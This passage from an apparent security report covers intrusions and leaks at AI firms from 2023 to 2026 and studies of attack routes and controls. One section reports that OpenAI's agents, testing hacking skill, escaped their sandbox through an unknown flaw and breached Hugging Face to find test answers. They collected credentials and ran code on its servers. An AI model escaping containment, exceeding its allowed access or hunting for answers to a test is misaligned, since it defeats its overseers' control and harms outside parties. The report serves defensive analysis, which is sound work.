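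In August 2026 Apple still knew of no successful attack on a device in Lockdown Mode, according to Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026). Three months later Adorno (2026), in *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode*, reported that hackers had demonstrated a jailbreak, which removes Apple's restrictions on a phone's software, with Lockdown Mode on. A spy could not necessarily do this remotely, but the demonstration is a good reason not to treat the setting as a guarantee. Lockdown Mode is still an easy choice for senior staff at a high-value target, though it was released too late to prevent the first Triangulation infections.

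### Uncommon, or seldom found?

There are few well-documented cases like these. In 2015 Kaspersky named two earlier hacks of security companies, RSA in 2011 and Bit9 in 2013, and said people had considered such incidents rare. By the end of 2023 it had found just over thirty zero-days in use against products from Adobe, Apple, Google and Microsoft.

Such attacks may be uncommon. Raiu thought Duqu 2.0 must have been very expensive. Attackers also risk losing a zero-day whenever they use it, because a single alert victim can get the flaw fixed for everyone. A group that can guess a password, as Midnight Blizzard did at Microsoft, has little reason to take that risk. Kaspersky's press release about Duqu 2.0 recommended an article called "How to mitigate 85% of all targeted attacks using 4 simple strategies". The figure comes from marketing, but it suggests that Kaspersky regarded its own breach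 as an exception.

The other possibility is that victims seldom find such attacks. Kaspersky employs many people to hunt for spies, yet both attacks went unnoticed there for months or years, and it discovered the first while testing a product that nobody else had. A ministry or a law firm with the same malware in memory might never have found it. Estimates of the damage are correspondingly vague. Schneier on Security's *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days* (2024) quotes a report that Triangulation hit "dozens if not thousands of iPhones".

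Apple's warnings to customers suggest that much spyware stays out of public view. Users in 110 countries received them in 2026, and John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, spoke of a "huge notification iceberg" behind the few cases that people make public. But the warnings are poor evidence about zero-days in particular, because the attacks are only suspected and spyware often uses old flaws, as in the case of Coruna.

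Both explanations are probably partly right. Cost is a convincing reason why most companies never face an attack like this, but a much less convincing one for the organisations that a state most wants to enter. Attackers would also take the most care to stay hidden from those organisations, so known cases probably understate the danger to high-value targets, though nobody can tell from the cases alone by how much.

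### Would the attackers have found another way?

The attackers probably got in through a message both times. In 2014 it was a suspected phishing email that most likely used a zero-day, and in the later campaign it was an invisible iMessage. No basic control would clearly have stopped either breach, though better use of logs might have shortened the Duqu intrusion, and Lockdown Mode might have protected the phones after 2022.

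The attackers would almost certainly have succeeded another way. Researchers exposed the Duqu group's tools in 2011, and the group came back with better ones. The developers of the Triangulation code seem to have been just as persistent. Kaspersky (2026) concluded from the code of the Coruna kit that they had kept extending the same framework and added support for newer Apple chips. Two of Coruna's five kernel exploits dated from after Kaspersky exposed the Triangulation campaign.

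## Leaks and intrusions at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Most of the losses that AI companies have made public required much less skill than the Kaspersky breach, and some involved no break-in. The spies who got into Kaspersky probably spent heavily on flaws that nobody else knew about. A state might also pay a great deal for what AI companies own, especially model weights, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's permission.

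### Leaked weights and an intruder in a forum, 2023 to 2024

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. About a week later somebody posted the weights on the anonymous message board 4chan, and Meta could no longer control who had them. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, but the simplest explanation is that an approved recipient passed the files on.

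Better security on Meta's own network would not have prevented the Llama leak, because Meta had sent the files out itself. Meta could have kept the weights and let researchers use the model over the internet, but that would have ruled out much of the research they wanted to do. The leak also did Meta limited harm. In July 2023, the company offered the weights of its next model, Llama 2, to almost anyone.

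Mistral, a French AI company, had a similar leak in January 2024, when an unfamiliar model appeared online and users noticed it behaved like one of Mistral's. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, said an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed that the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners and was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

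OpenAI has not explained publicly how the intruder got in, so outsiders cannot tell whether a basic control would have stopped the theft. If the intruder was a private individual, as the company believed, a state could presumably have done the same. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an employee, wrote to the board after the breach that OpenAI was not doing enough to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

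### Anthropic's two exposures in March 2026

Anthropic kept the images, documents and drafts for its website in a data store that anyone could search without logging in. Files were public unless someone marked them private, and Anthropic had apparently forgotten to mark some of them. Nolan reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (2026) that close to 3,000 unpublished files were public. Many were leftover banners and logos, but others described an unreleased AI model and a private retreat for chief executives.

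Anthropic closed off the files after Nolan's magazine, Fortune, alerted it on 26 March. The company blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" (the settings of its content management system). It said the material consisted of early drafts and did not involve customer data, AI systems or security architecture.

Days later Anthropic exposed something more valuable, the source code of its popular programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic distributes the tool through npm, a public registry for sharing software packages, and had published a package that included the original source code as well as the finished program. The leak came to about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026). The code was for the tool's "harness", the software around the model that gives it instructions for using other programs and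 sets rules for its behaviour. Competitors could copy ideas from it, and attackers could study it for ways past the safeguards. The leak did not include the model's weights.

Anthropic called this "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". That is correct if a breach requires an intruder, but outsiders still got confidential code, which would be just as useful to a competitor either way.

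"Human error" is also an incomplete explanation, because a company that often publishes software has to expect such mistakes and catch them before release. Roy Paz of LayerX Security thought somebody had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this. If Anthropic is right, the normal safeguards were too weak to catch half a million lines of source code. Anthropic had also exposed the code of an early version of the same tool in February 2025, so it had 13 months to add a check.

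Nobody had to bypass a security control to get any of this material. A default setting exposed the website files, and a badly assembled package exposed the code. Safe settings are on any list of basics, and keeping files private by default would have prevented the first exposure. An automatic check of each package's contents would very probably have prevented the second. Cyber Essentials does not require such a check, but it takes little effort, and the earlier leak had shown that Anthropic needed one.

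There was no attacker, so it makes little sense to ask whether one would have succeeded another way. The people who publicised the material would probably not have broken into Anthropic to get it. A determined competitor could have learned part of what was in the source code by reverse-engineering the program that every user receives, though much more slowly than by reading the code itself. These are the clearest basic failures on AI companies' public record, but the known harm from them is small.

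### Poisoned packages and a contractor's access

Several other losses in the spring of 2026 came through suppliers. LiteLLM is free software that connects programs to different companies' AI models. On 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. These versions searched the user's computer for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes.

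LiteLLM believes the compromise began with Trivy, a tool it used to scan its own software for security problems. According to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*, attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. They then probably used credentials stolen through Trivy to publish the malicious versions of LiteLLM.

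The best-known victim was Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Lapsus$, a gang that steals companies' data for extortion, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Mercor confirmed the breach but did not answer questions about the gang's claims. Reports that the data revealed customers' secret AI projects were also unconfirmed.

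Information from Mercor may have helped outsiders reach an Anthropic model. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group had been using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location with the help of details about Anthropic's past practices leaked in the Mercor breach.

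Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the incident had not affected Anthropic's own systems. If the report is right, the group could use the model but did not have its weights. Anthropic can cut off access, but it could not take back copied weights. Keeping a web address secret is a poor substitute for checking who is allowed in. Because one member of the group already had some legitimate access, the case also partly resembles the insider thefts at the CIA and Google.

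In May TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack, published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of free tools for building websites. The malware included a worm that spreads by itself from a developer's computer to the packages that developer publishes.

- At OpenAI the worm infected two employees' devices and took credentials from internal code repositories, as SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reported. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) said the company had found no evidence that the attackers reached user data or compromised its production systems or intellectual property. It still decided to replace the certificates that prove its Mac applications are genuine, so users had to update them.
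- At Mistral the worm infected one developer's device and led to malicious versions of the company's own packages. Mistral (2026) said they were available for a few hours, and that some of them did not work because they referred to a file that did not exist. It found no effect on its wider infrastructure. The hackers offered what they said were 450 of Mistral's code repositories for sale. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, Mistral confirmed that the attack had contaminated its packages but said that its core systems and user data were unaffected.

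As with SolarWinds, organisations that installed the newest version of LiteLLM immediately were more likely to be hit. Those that had pinned LiteLLM, meaning they had set their systems to stay on a specific version, were safe. Pinning takes almost no effort, but an organisation that never updates will miss security fixes. A reasonable compromise is to install urgent fixes quickly and delay other releases. In the LiteLLM case, a delay of one hour would have been enough. Waiting works only if someone else discovers the malware in the meantime, so it would have done little against the back door in SolarWinds' Orion software, which stayed hidden for months.

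### OpenAI's models inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 it discovered an intrusion that turned out to be by OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability in an isolated environment, using a test called ExploitGym. Without a person directing the individual steps, the agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and went looking for them.

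OpenAI (2026) described the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". Hugging Face wrote in its technical timeline that "the individual weaknesses" in its defences "were familiar" (quoted in skybrian, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*). The company thought that a capable human attacker could have found and exploited the same flaws.

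#### How the agents got in

The agents began with credentials that other people had left exposed. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset on 10 July and shared them with the other agents. The agents also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put on the internet without a login, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal's own systems were not compromised.

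On 11 July an agent uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, whose servers process uploaded datasets automatically, for example to show visitors the first few rows. The dataset caused the server to read files from its own disk and return them, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. The server also ran a command hidden in a dataset's configuration, which let the agents run their own programs on Hugging Face's machines.

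The agents then looked for more powerful credentials. A cloud server can usually request temporary credentials from an internal address called the metadata service, and programs on these servers could reach it. The agents also found a credential for a tool that connected several groups of servers. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that this credential carried full administrator rights because somebody had set up the account incorrectly. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in one place to administrative access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

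#### What they reached

By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 production servers, taken complete control of at least one, and downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for its VPN, cloud accounts and internal messaging.

Customers lost much less. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a related test, CyberGym. The only customer records they read were technical data about searches.

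Hugging Face's first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models or datasets. OpenAI later added that the agents had modified a private code repository and proposed a code change, which nobody accepted. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to its code. This is compatible with OpenAI's account if Hugging Face meant that no such changes remained, since OpenAI says that somebody deleted the altered branch.

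Customers lost little partly because the agents were looking for test answers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, said in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) that the agents ran every destructive command they sent to the company's cloud services only as a simulation. An extortion gang with the same access could have done far more damage.

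#### Which weaknesses mattered

Hugging Face named four weaknesses: unsafe processing of datasets, an exposed metadata service, overly broad access and credentials that stayed valid for too long. The first was a flaw in the company's own software, so there was no update to install. It resembles the missing check in Microsoft's mail system. The other three are closer to basic hygiene failures, because limiting access rights would have addressed much of the problem.

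OpenAI's report describes one agent that obtained a server's temporary credentials and tried to use them to read secrets belonging to the wider group of servers. The attempt failed because those credentials covered only that server and the program running on it. Other agents got much further with the connecting tool's credential, which had far too many rights. Limiting access therefore worked where Hugging Face had done it, against the same kind of attacker in the same week. The comparison is rough, since the agents did not all try the same things, but it is better evidence than a guess about a hypothetical network.

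SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly concludes that the remedy is still to limit each account's rights, use short-lived credentials and watch how automated accounts behave.

The agents' persistence was more unusual than their methods. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions, most of which failed. The agents score highly on speed by Buchanan's tests but rather poorly on discretion, because each failed attempt gave somebody another chance to notice them. OpenAI and Hugging Face can both be right, because the agents needed real skill to link so many weaknesses without human help, but they would have had fewer weaknesses to link if Hugging Face had limited access more tightly.

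#### How each company noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort through security alerts and connect related ones. The detection was useful but slow. The agents did most of their damage on Saturday 11 July and Sunday 12 July, before Hugging Face stopped them on Monday.

Commentators on the company's timeline disagree about what went wrong over that weekend. noze writes that several tools raised alerts but nothing connected them in time, while Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says that the system did connect them but failed to alert the staff on call. On either account, the information was available and nobody acted on it. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

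Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote an outside review of the incident, offered a partial defence in a post for SANS, a security training organisation. He wrote that each early probe was too minor to trigger an urgent alert. He also said the clean-up was hard because the agents had scattered test code that was indistinguishable from real malware, so Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. When its staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the models refused much of the work because it looked like hacking, and the staff instead used a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines.

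OpenAI noticed the intrusion after Hugging Face did. In its first statement, OpenAI said accurately that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but it did not say when. According to the August report, the alert came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July, partly because credentials it had found matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI had also had an earlier warning on 27 June, when its staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

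Activity inside OpenAI's own research network set off the July alert. The agents had used a published flaw in Linux to take control of the machine they were running on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that agents were able to read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring. The flaw was recent, so OpenAI may still have been within the 14 days that Cyber Essentials allows for an update, though that is a long time to leave a published flaw unpatched on a machine running a program that is trying to break out.

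#### The three questions

The agents got into Hugging Face's servers through the booby-trapped datasets. The exposed user credentials made this easier but were probably not essential, because the public can open accounts and upload data to the site.

No single basic control would clearly have prevented all of the losses. The first trick gave the agents a server's own credentials, and one agent used such a credential to copy some rows from a private dataset. Tighter access rights would not have prevented that, but they would probably have kept the agents out of the source code and the internal network, which were the more serious losses for Hugging Face. An urgent alert on the Saturday could also have ended the intrusion at least a day sooner.

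It is hard to judge whether the agents would have succeeded another way. They tried thousands of things, returned to earlier leads and had found more than one flaw in the dataset servers, so fixing any one weakness would probably only have delayed them. But they were not targeting Hugging Face for its own sake. If it had been well defended, they might have looked for the answers elsewhere or run out of time on the test.

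### What the companies lost, and how

| Date | Company | What outsiders obtained | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Meta | LLaMA weights | Probably an approved recipient |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Details of its technology from a staff forum | Not public |
| January 2024 | Mistral | Weights of an older model | A customer's employee |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Unpublished drafts and plans | Files public by default |
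| March 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Code source | Packaging mistake |
| March 2026 | Mercor | Not confirmed; gang claims code and database records | Poisoned package |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Use of Mythos Preview, as reported | Contractor's access and a guessed location |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Credentials from code repositories | Poisoned package |
| May 2026 | Mistral | Not confirmed; hackers claim 450 code repositories | Poisoned package |
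| July 2026 | Hugging Face | Credentials, private code and five customer datasets | Unsafe data processing and broad access |

Outsiders obtained weights in two of these cases, both after the developer had given copies to people outside the company. The losses of code and credentials had more varied causes, namely a packaging mistake, poisoned packages, an intrusion and Linwei Ding's insider theft from Google. Confirmed losses of customer data are small, though Mercor's could turn out to be large.

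Anthropic's two exposures are clear failures of basic hygiene, as are Hugging Face's broad access rights. The poisoned packages fit this explanation less well because the victims had trusted ordinary software from its usual source, though pinning dependencies would have protected some of them. Nobody can classify the OpenAI forum case without knowing how the intruder got in.

No one has publicly said that any of these intruders worked for a state. That is a large gap in the record, because developers of the most capable models have most reason to fear states. The cases show how AI companies lose information to careless releases, criminals and their own industry's models, but they are much weaker evidence about what would stop an intelligence service.

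### No confirmed theft of a closed frontier model

A closed frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, with weights that its developer keeps private. As of December 2026, no company or government appears to have publicly confirmed that anybody has stolen such a model's weights. Mistral's leak comes closest, but it involved an older model that the company had already shared with customers.

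Perhaps no intruder has succeeded in stealing model weights. Developers have more reason to protect weights than website drafts, and the intruder in OpenAI's forum did not reach the systems that held its models. The files are also large. The biggest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, and newer models can be much bigger. But size helps only if the developer limits or monitors what leaves its network, since South Staffordshire lost more than 4.1 terabytes without noticing.

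A theft could also have gone unnoticed. Copying model weights leaves the originals intact, and a state that had stolen them could run the model privately for years. The CIA learned of its loss only because WikiLeaks announced it, and Microsoft still cannot say for certain how attackers obtained its signing key.

A company could also know about a theft and not disclose it. OpenAI did not publicly disclose the forum intrusion, and a newspaper reported it more than a year later. Many breach-reporting laws mainly cover personal data, so a theft of weights alone might not trigger them.

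No theft of a leading model's weights has been confirmed. This is fairly good evidence that criminals who steal data for money or attention haven't taken any. Lapsus$ and TeamPCP advertise what they take, and a gang with such weights would probably have tried to sell them or boasted about them. It is poor evidence that states haven't taken any, because they would have good reason to keep a theft secret.

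## What large samples show about entry routes and basic controls

Famous breaches are an unrepresentative sample, because people write about breaches that are large, embarrassing or well documented. Larger collections of attacks give a better idea of how often intruders rely on old flaws, stolen passwords or deceptive messages. The most relevant collection covers only advanced persistent threats (APTs), the groups that high-value targets have most reason to fear.

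### 352 campaigns by 86 groups

In *Software Updates Strategies* (2022), Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci reviewed more than 500 public reports and blog posts about 86 APT groups. They identified 352 campaigns, or individual operations by a group, from 2008 to January 2020. Two researchers read each report separately and recorded the date, the route of entry and any software flaws the attackers used. A third settled their disagreements, which affected 42 of 652 entries and mostly concerned the route of entry, because reports often describe it loosely.

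In 190 campaigns, the researchers found no sign that the attackers had used a software flaw. The attackers used at least one flaw in the other 162, and in 119 of those they used only published flaws, meaning those already listed in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. In the remaining 43, they used at least one flaw before the database listed it.

Spear phishing was by far the most common way in, used in 130 of the campaigns that exploited no software flaw and 122 of those that exploited one. Attackers exploited Microsoft Office flaws in 68 campaigns. The researchers recorded supply-chain compromise, as at SolarWinds, in only five campaigns and the use of valid accounts, as at OPM, in only four.

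### 34% or 88%?

If basic hygiene means only patching, 119 of the 352 campaigns (34%) depended on a basic failure. If every campaign counts as a basic failure unless the attackers used an unpublished flaw, the total rises to 309 (88%). The difference is the 190 campaigns without a known flaw, which only the second definition counts as basic failures.

The higher figure overstates the role of poor hygiene because it counts every successful phishing message as a basic failure. Some of these victims probably neglected basics such as MFA or a list of approved applications, but the dataset does not record which victims had these controls. An employee of a well-run organisation can also fall for a convincing message.

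The lower figure leaves out MFA, secure settings and access rights, so it misses much of what people mean by hygiene. It isn't a firm minimum either, because it may include attacks that prompt updates wouldn't have stopped. APTs first exploited about 27% of the flaws in the dataset within a month after publication, and a victim attacked on the tenth day could still have been within the 14-day limit for updates in Cyber Essentials. Some published flaws also had no fix yet. Conversely, a vendor can release a fix before the database lists the flaw, so prompt updates might have stopped some of the 43 campaigns that used unpublished flaws.

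The researchers could not determine the route of entry in 47 campaigns. Up to 38 of these are among the 190 with no known flaw, and the attackers may have used a flaw that nobody found or reported. If all 38 involved published flaws, the lower figure would rise from 34% to 45%. If all 38 involved unpublished flaws, the higher figure would fall from 88% to 77%. Either change would be about 11 percentage points, compared with the 54-point difference between the two definitions.

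Unpublished flaws featured in a minority of these APT campaigns, whichever definition is used. The recorded share is 12%, and it would rise to 23% if all the undetermined cases involved such flaws. However, public reports may over-represent clumsy attackers, who are easier to catch.

### How much would faster updates have helped?

Di Tizio and colleagues also simulated how companies with different update policies would have fared against these campaigns. They chose five common Windows programs: Microsoft Office 2016, Oracle's Java, and Adobe's Acrobat Reader, Flash Player and Air. Attackers exploited flaws in these programs in about 70 (44%) of the 162 campaigns that used any flaw.

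For each policy, the researchers listed which version of each program an imaginary company would have installed each month. They also listed which versions each campaign could attack, starting in the month the campaign was first observed. If the company ever had a version that a campaign could attack, they counted that campaign as able to succeed.

Most reports give only the month of an attack, so the researchers could not tell whether a company that updated in the same month did so in time. They ran the analysis twice, once assuming the update came first and once assuming the attack did. The lower figure in each range below assumes the update came first.

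| Update policy | Updates installed over 12 years | Campaigns able to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Every update, immediately | 360 | 22–58% |
| Every update, after one month | 357 | 58–64% |
| Only when a flaw is published, after one month | 44 | 61–67% |
| Every update, after three months | 350 | 72–75% |
| Every update, after seven months | 337 | 86–88% |

Even in the best case, more than a fifth of the campaigns could have succeeded against a company that installed every update immediately. The range for immediate updating is wide because a few days make a large difference. For a company that follows the 14-day rule in Cyber Essentials, the share would be between 22% and 58%, and monthly data cannot narrow that range.

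These percentages are probably too high. The researchers assumed that a campaign could attack the company at any time from its start until 2020. They also ignored every defence except updates, and counted any vulnerable version as a potential success. The comparisons between policies are more reliable than the individual figures.

The simulation also leaves out the 190 campaigns that used no known flaw, which updates could not have affected. As a rough estimate, if the five programs are typical of all the software that APTs attacked, immediate updates would have defeated 42 to 78% of the campaigns that used a flaw, or only 19 to 36% of all 352 campaigns.

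Two of the researchers, Massacci and Di Tizio, classed the advice to keep all software up to date as "security theatre" in *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023). They wrote that "software updates are not the answer" to the question of how to have more security. They pointed out that most companies need time to test an update before they install it, because it may break something. A company that takes a month to test every update is about as exposed as one that waits until somebody publishes a flaw and then takes a month, but the second company installs about an eighth as many updates. Massacci and Di Tizio would rather make software companies liable for their defects than blame customers for slow updates.

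This is a good argument against installing every new version but a much weaker one against patching, because the company with 44 updates still responds to every published flaw. In the same simulation, a company that took seven months to respond would have been open to about 85% of the campaigns, compared with 61–67% for one that took a month. Cyber Essentials also requires something close to the 44-update policy, but with faster updates.

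### How attackers got in during 2025

Attackers have changed their methods since early 2020, when the APT dataset ends. Verizon, a US telecoms company, publishes an annual study based on records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic companies, police forces and insurers. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. The period covered is November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

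Exploited flaws were the most common known way in, at 31% of breaches, followed by phishing at 16% and stolen credentials at 13%. The year before, stolen credentials ranked first and exploited flaws accounted for 20%. The fall in stolen credentials is partly due to a change in how Verizon categorizes breaches. Security Point Break (2026) noted that Verizon now has a separate category for pretexting, in which an attacker wins someone's trust with an invented story.

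The 31% includes zero-days as well as published flaws, so prompt updates could not have prevented all of those breaches. But Verizon also found that organisations were slow to patch. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of those known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix was 43 days, about three times what Cyber Essentials allows. This was partly because the typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix than the year before.

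Most organisations in Verizon's sample are not high-value targets. Small and medium-sized businesses suffered 7,152 of the breaches, and their attackers wanted money. Ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays, featured in 48% of all breaches. Unlike a spy who wants the files of one particular agency, a criminal who wants a ransom can usually move on to an easier victim.

Verizon's figures for individual sectors give some idea of what changes when more of the attackers are spies:

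| Victims | Espionage motive | Exploited flaw | Phishing | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and medium-sized businesses | About 0% | 26% | 9% | 13% |
| Healthcare | 2% | 20% | 14% | 11% |
| Finance and insurance | 3% | 22% | 20% | 15% |
| Manufacturing | 15% | 38% | 13% | 11% |
| Retail | 19% | 42% | 9% | 14% |
| Education | 21% | 34% | 22% | 8% |
| Public administration | 33% | 40% | 20% | 8% |

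Attackers exploited flaws more often in the sectors where espionage was more common. These sectors differ in other ways too, so the table is only suggestive. The previous year's edition had more direct evidence. DomainTools (2025) reported that attackers exploited a flaw to get into about 70% of espionage victims, compared with 20% of victims overall.

That 70% is well above the 46% of APT campaigns in which Di Tizio and colleagues found any flaw. The two samples come from different kinds of sources, which may explain some of the difference. Attackers have probably also changed their targets. In the older campaigns, they mostly attacked programs on employees' computers, such as Office. More recently, they have turned to VPNs and other devices at the edge of a network, which they can reach over the internet without deceiving anyone. DomainTools noted that the share for such devices grew from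 3% to 22% in a year.

### Zero-days that become old flaws

Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, has a sample somewhat closer to high-value targets. Its clients hired specialists to deal with what Mandiant considers targeted attacks, and technology companies were the largest group in 2025, at 17%. But many attackers were still ordinary criminals. Mandiant found that attackers had tried to make money in 30% of its cases, mostly through extortion.

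Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that attackers exploited a flaw in 32% of the cases where investigators could identify the route of entry. Voice phishing, in which the attacker talks to an employee by phone, came second at 11%. In another 10%, an intruder used access that a different group had already gained. Stolen credentials accounted for 9% and email phishing for 6%.

The cases where investigators could not identify the entry route are unlikely to be a random sample. Kutscher (2026), a vice-president at Mandiant, wrote in a summary also called *M-Trends 2026* that spies using the BRICKSTORM back door had stayed in networks for almost 400 days. Organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days, so they no longer had any record of the entry when they found these intruders. Espionage cases went undiscovered for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days for all cases, so spies are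 probably under-represented in the percentages for entry routes.

The three flaws that Mandiant saw most often in 2025 were all zero-days when attackers began to use them. They affected internet-facing business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Attackers kept using them after the fixes came out, so these cases are weaker evidence than they seem against the view that old flaws do most of the damage. Google's analysts believe that at least four groups exploited the SAP flaw before SAP released its fix in April 2025, and they tracked six more that did so afterwards. At least two groups exploited Microsoft's SharePoint flaw before the fix, and another three did so after it.

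The same flaw can therefore be an unavoidable zero-day for one victim and a basic patching failure for another. A study that classifies flaws will count the SAP flaw as a zero-day, while a study that classifies breaches has to check when each one happened. The date of the breach matters more than the flaw's classification to an organisation that wants to know whether patching would have helped.

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's study classifying zero-day flaws, counts 90 that attackers used in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the 100 of 2023. A record 43 were in products for organisations, and about half of those were in security and networking products. For the first time, spyware vendors accounted for more of the attributed zero-days than traditional state espionage groups did. The study links at least ten to Chinese espionage groups and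 nine to financially motivated groups.

This count cannot be converted into a share of breaches, because each zero-day counts once, however many victims it had. A phone zero-day may be used to spy on a handful of people, while criminals used the Oracle flaw against numerous organisations. The count also includes only detected zero-days. Charrier and colleagues think it probably understates attacks on edge devices, since most of these cannot run the software that detects intruders.

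Some of these zero-days were basic failures by the companies that made the products. Charrier and colleagues found that SQL injection and similar flaws were common in networking and security appliances with web interfaces. TalkTalk's web pages had the same type of weakness in 2015. When a supplier makes this mistake, its customers have no update to install, so even a careful customer may be exposed to a simple attack. Customers can only keep such devices off the public internet where possible and monitor the rest.

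Zero-day attacks are also increasing fast enough to weaken the case for relying on updates. Kutscher estimated that the first attack came, on average, seven days before the release of a fix. A few zero-days that attackers exploited for months would skew this average, but it suggests that the optimistic half of the update simulation, in which the company always updates before the attack, has become less realistic.

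Kutscher still wrote that the "vast majority" of successful intrusions stem from "fundamental human and systemic failures". This claim is broader than one about basic hygiene, since it would cover an employee deceived by a skilled caller as well as a company that never installed MFA. Mandiant's figures for entry routes do not establish either claim, because almost a third of the identified cases began with an exploited flaw and the most frequently exploited flaws started out as zero-days.

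### Which controls reduce losses most?

Counts of entry routes show how attackers got in, but not whether the recommended controls would have stopped them. Surprisingly little systematic evidence exists on this. *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, from Indiana University's Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research, describes the center "clawing together" whatever systematic studies it can find.

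*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed academic studies and industry papers that measured how well security controls work. Attack surface management consistently ranked first, followed by patch cadence, which is how quickly an organisation installs updates. Attack surface management means finding the systems that an organisation exposes to the internet and removing or protecting them.

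This ranking fits the breaches at TalkTalk and Optus, which both began with neglected web systems. The first-ranked control also makes the second more effective, because organizations don't patch servers they have forgotten about.

The high rank for patching seems to conflict with Massacci and Di Tizio's view that updates are not the answer. Part of the explanation is that Woods and Seymour wanted to guide firms in general, and most firms mainly face criminals who search the internet for easy victims. Being harder to enter than its neighbours helps an organisation a lot against such attackers, but less against a state that has already chosen it as a target. Both researchers also work for Coalition, which sells cyber insurance, though Woods is at the University of Edinburgh as well. An insurer has good reason to find out what prevents claims, but the losses it pays for are not those of an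 intelligence agency or a frontier AI developer.

### MFA against bots, phishers and targeted attackers

Researchers have compared how MFA performs against different kinds of attackers. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) studied more than 350,000 attempts to take over Google accounts, nearly all of them in early 2018. In each attempt, the attacker faced an extra check, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. These checks use much the same technology as MFA, but Google mostly showed them only when a login looked suspicious, whereas MFA normally applies to everyone.

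The researchers separated automated bots, phishers who steal passwords in bulk, and attackers who had picked out a particular person. They then calculated how often each check kept the attacker out:

| Extra check | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the last login location | 100% | 10% | Too few cases |
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
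| Security key | 100% | 100% | Two attempts, both stopped |

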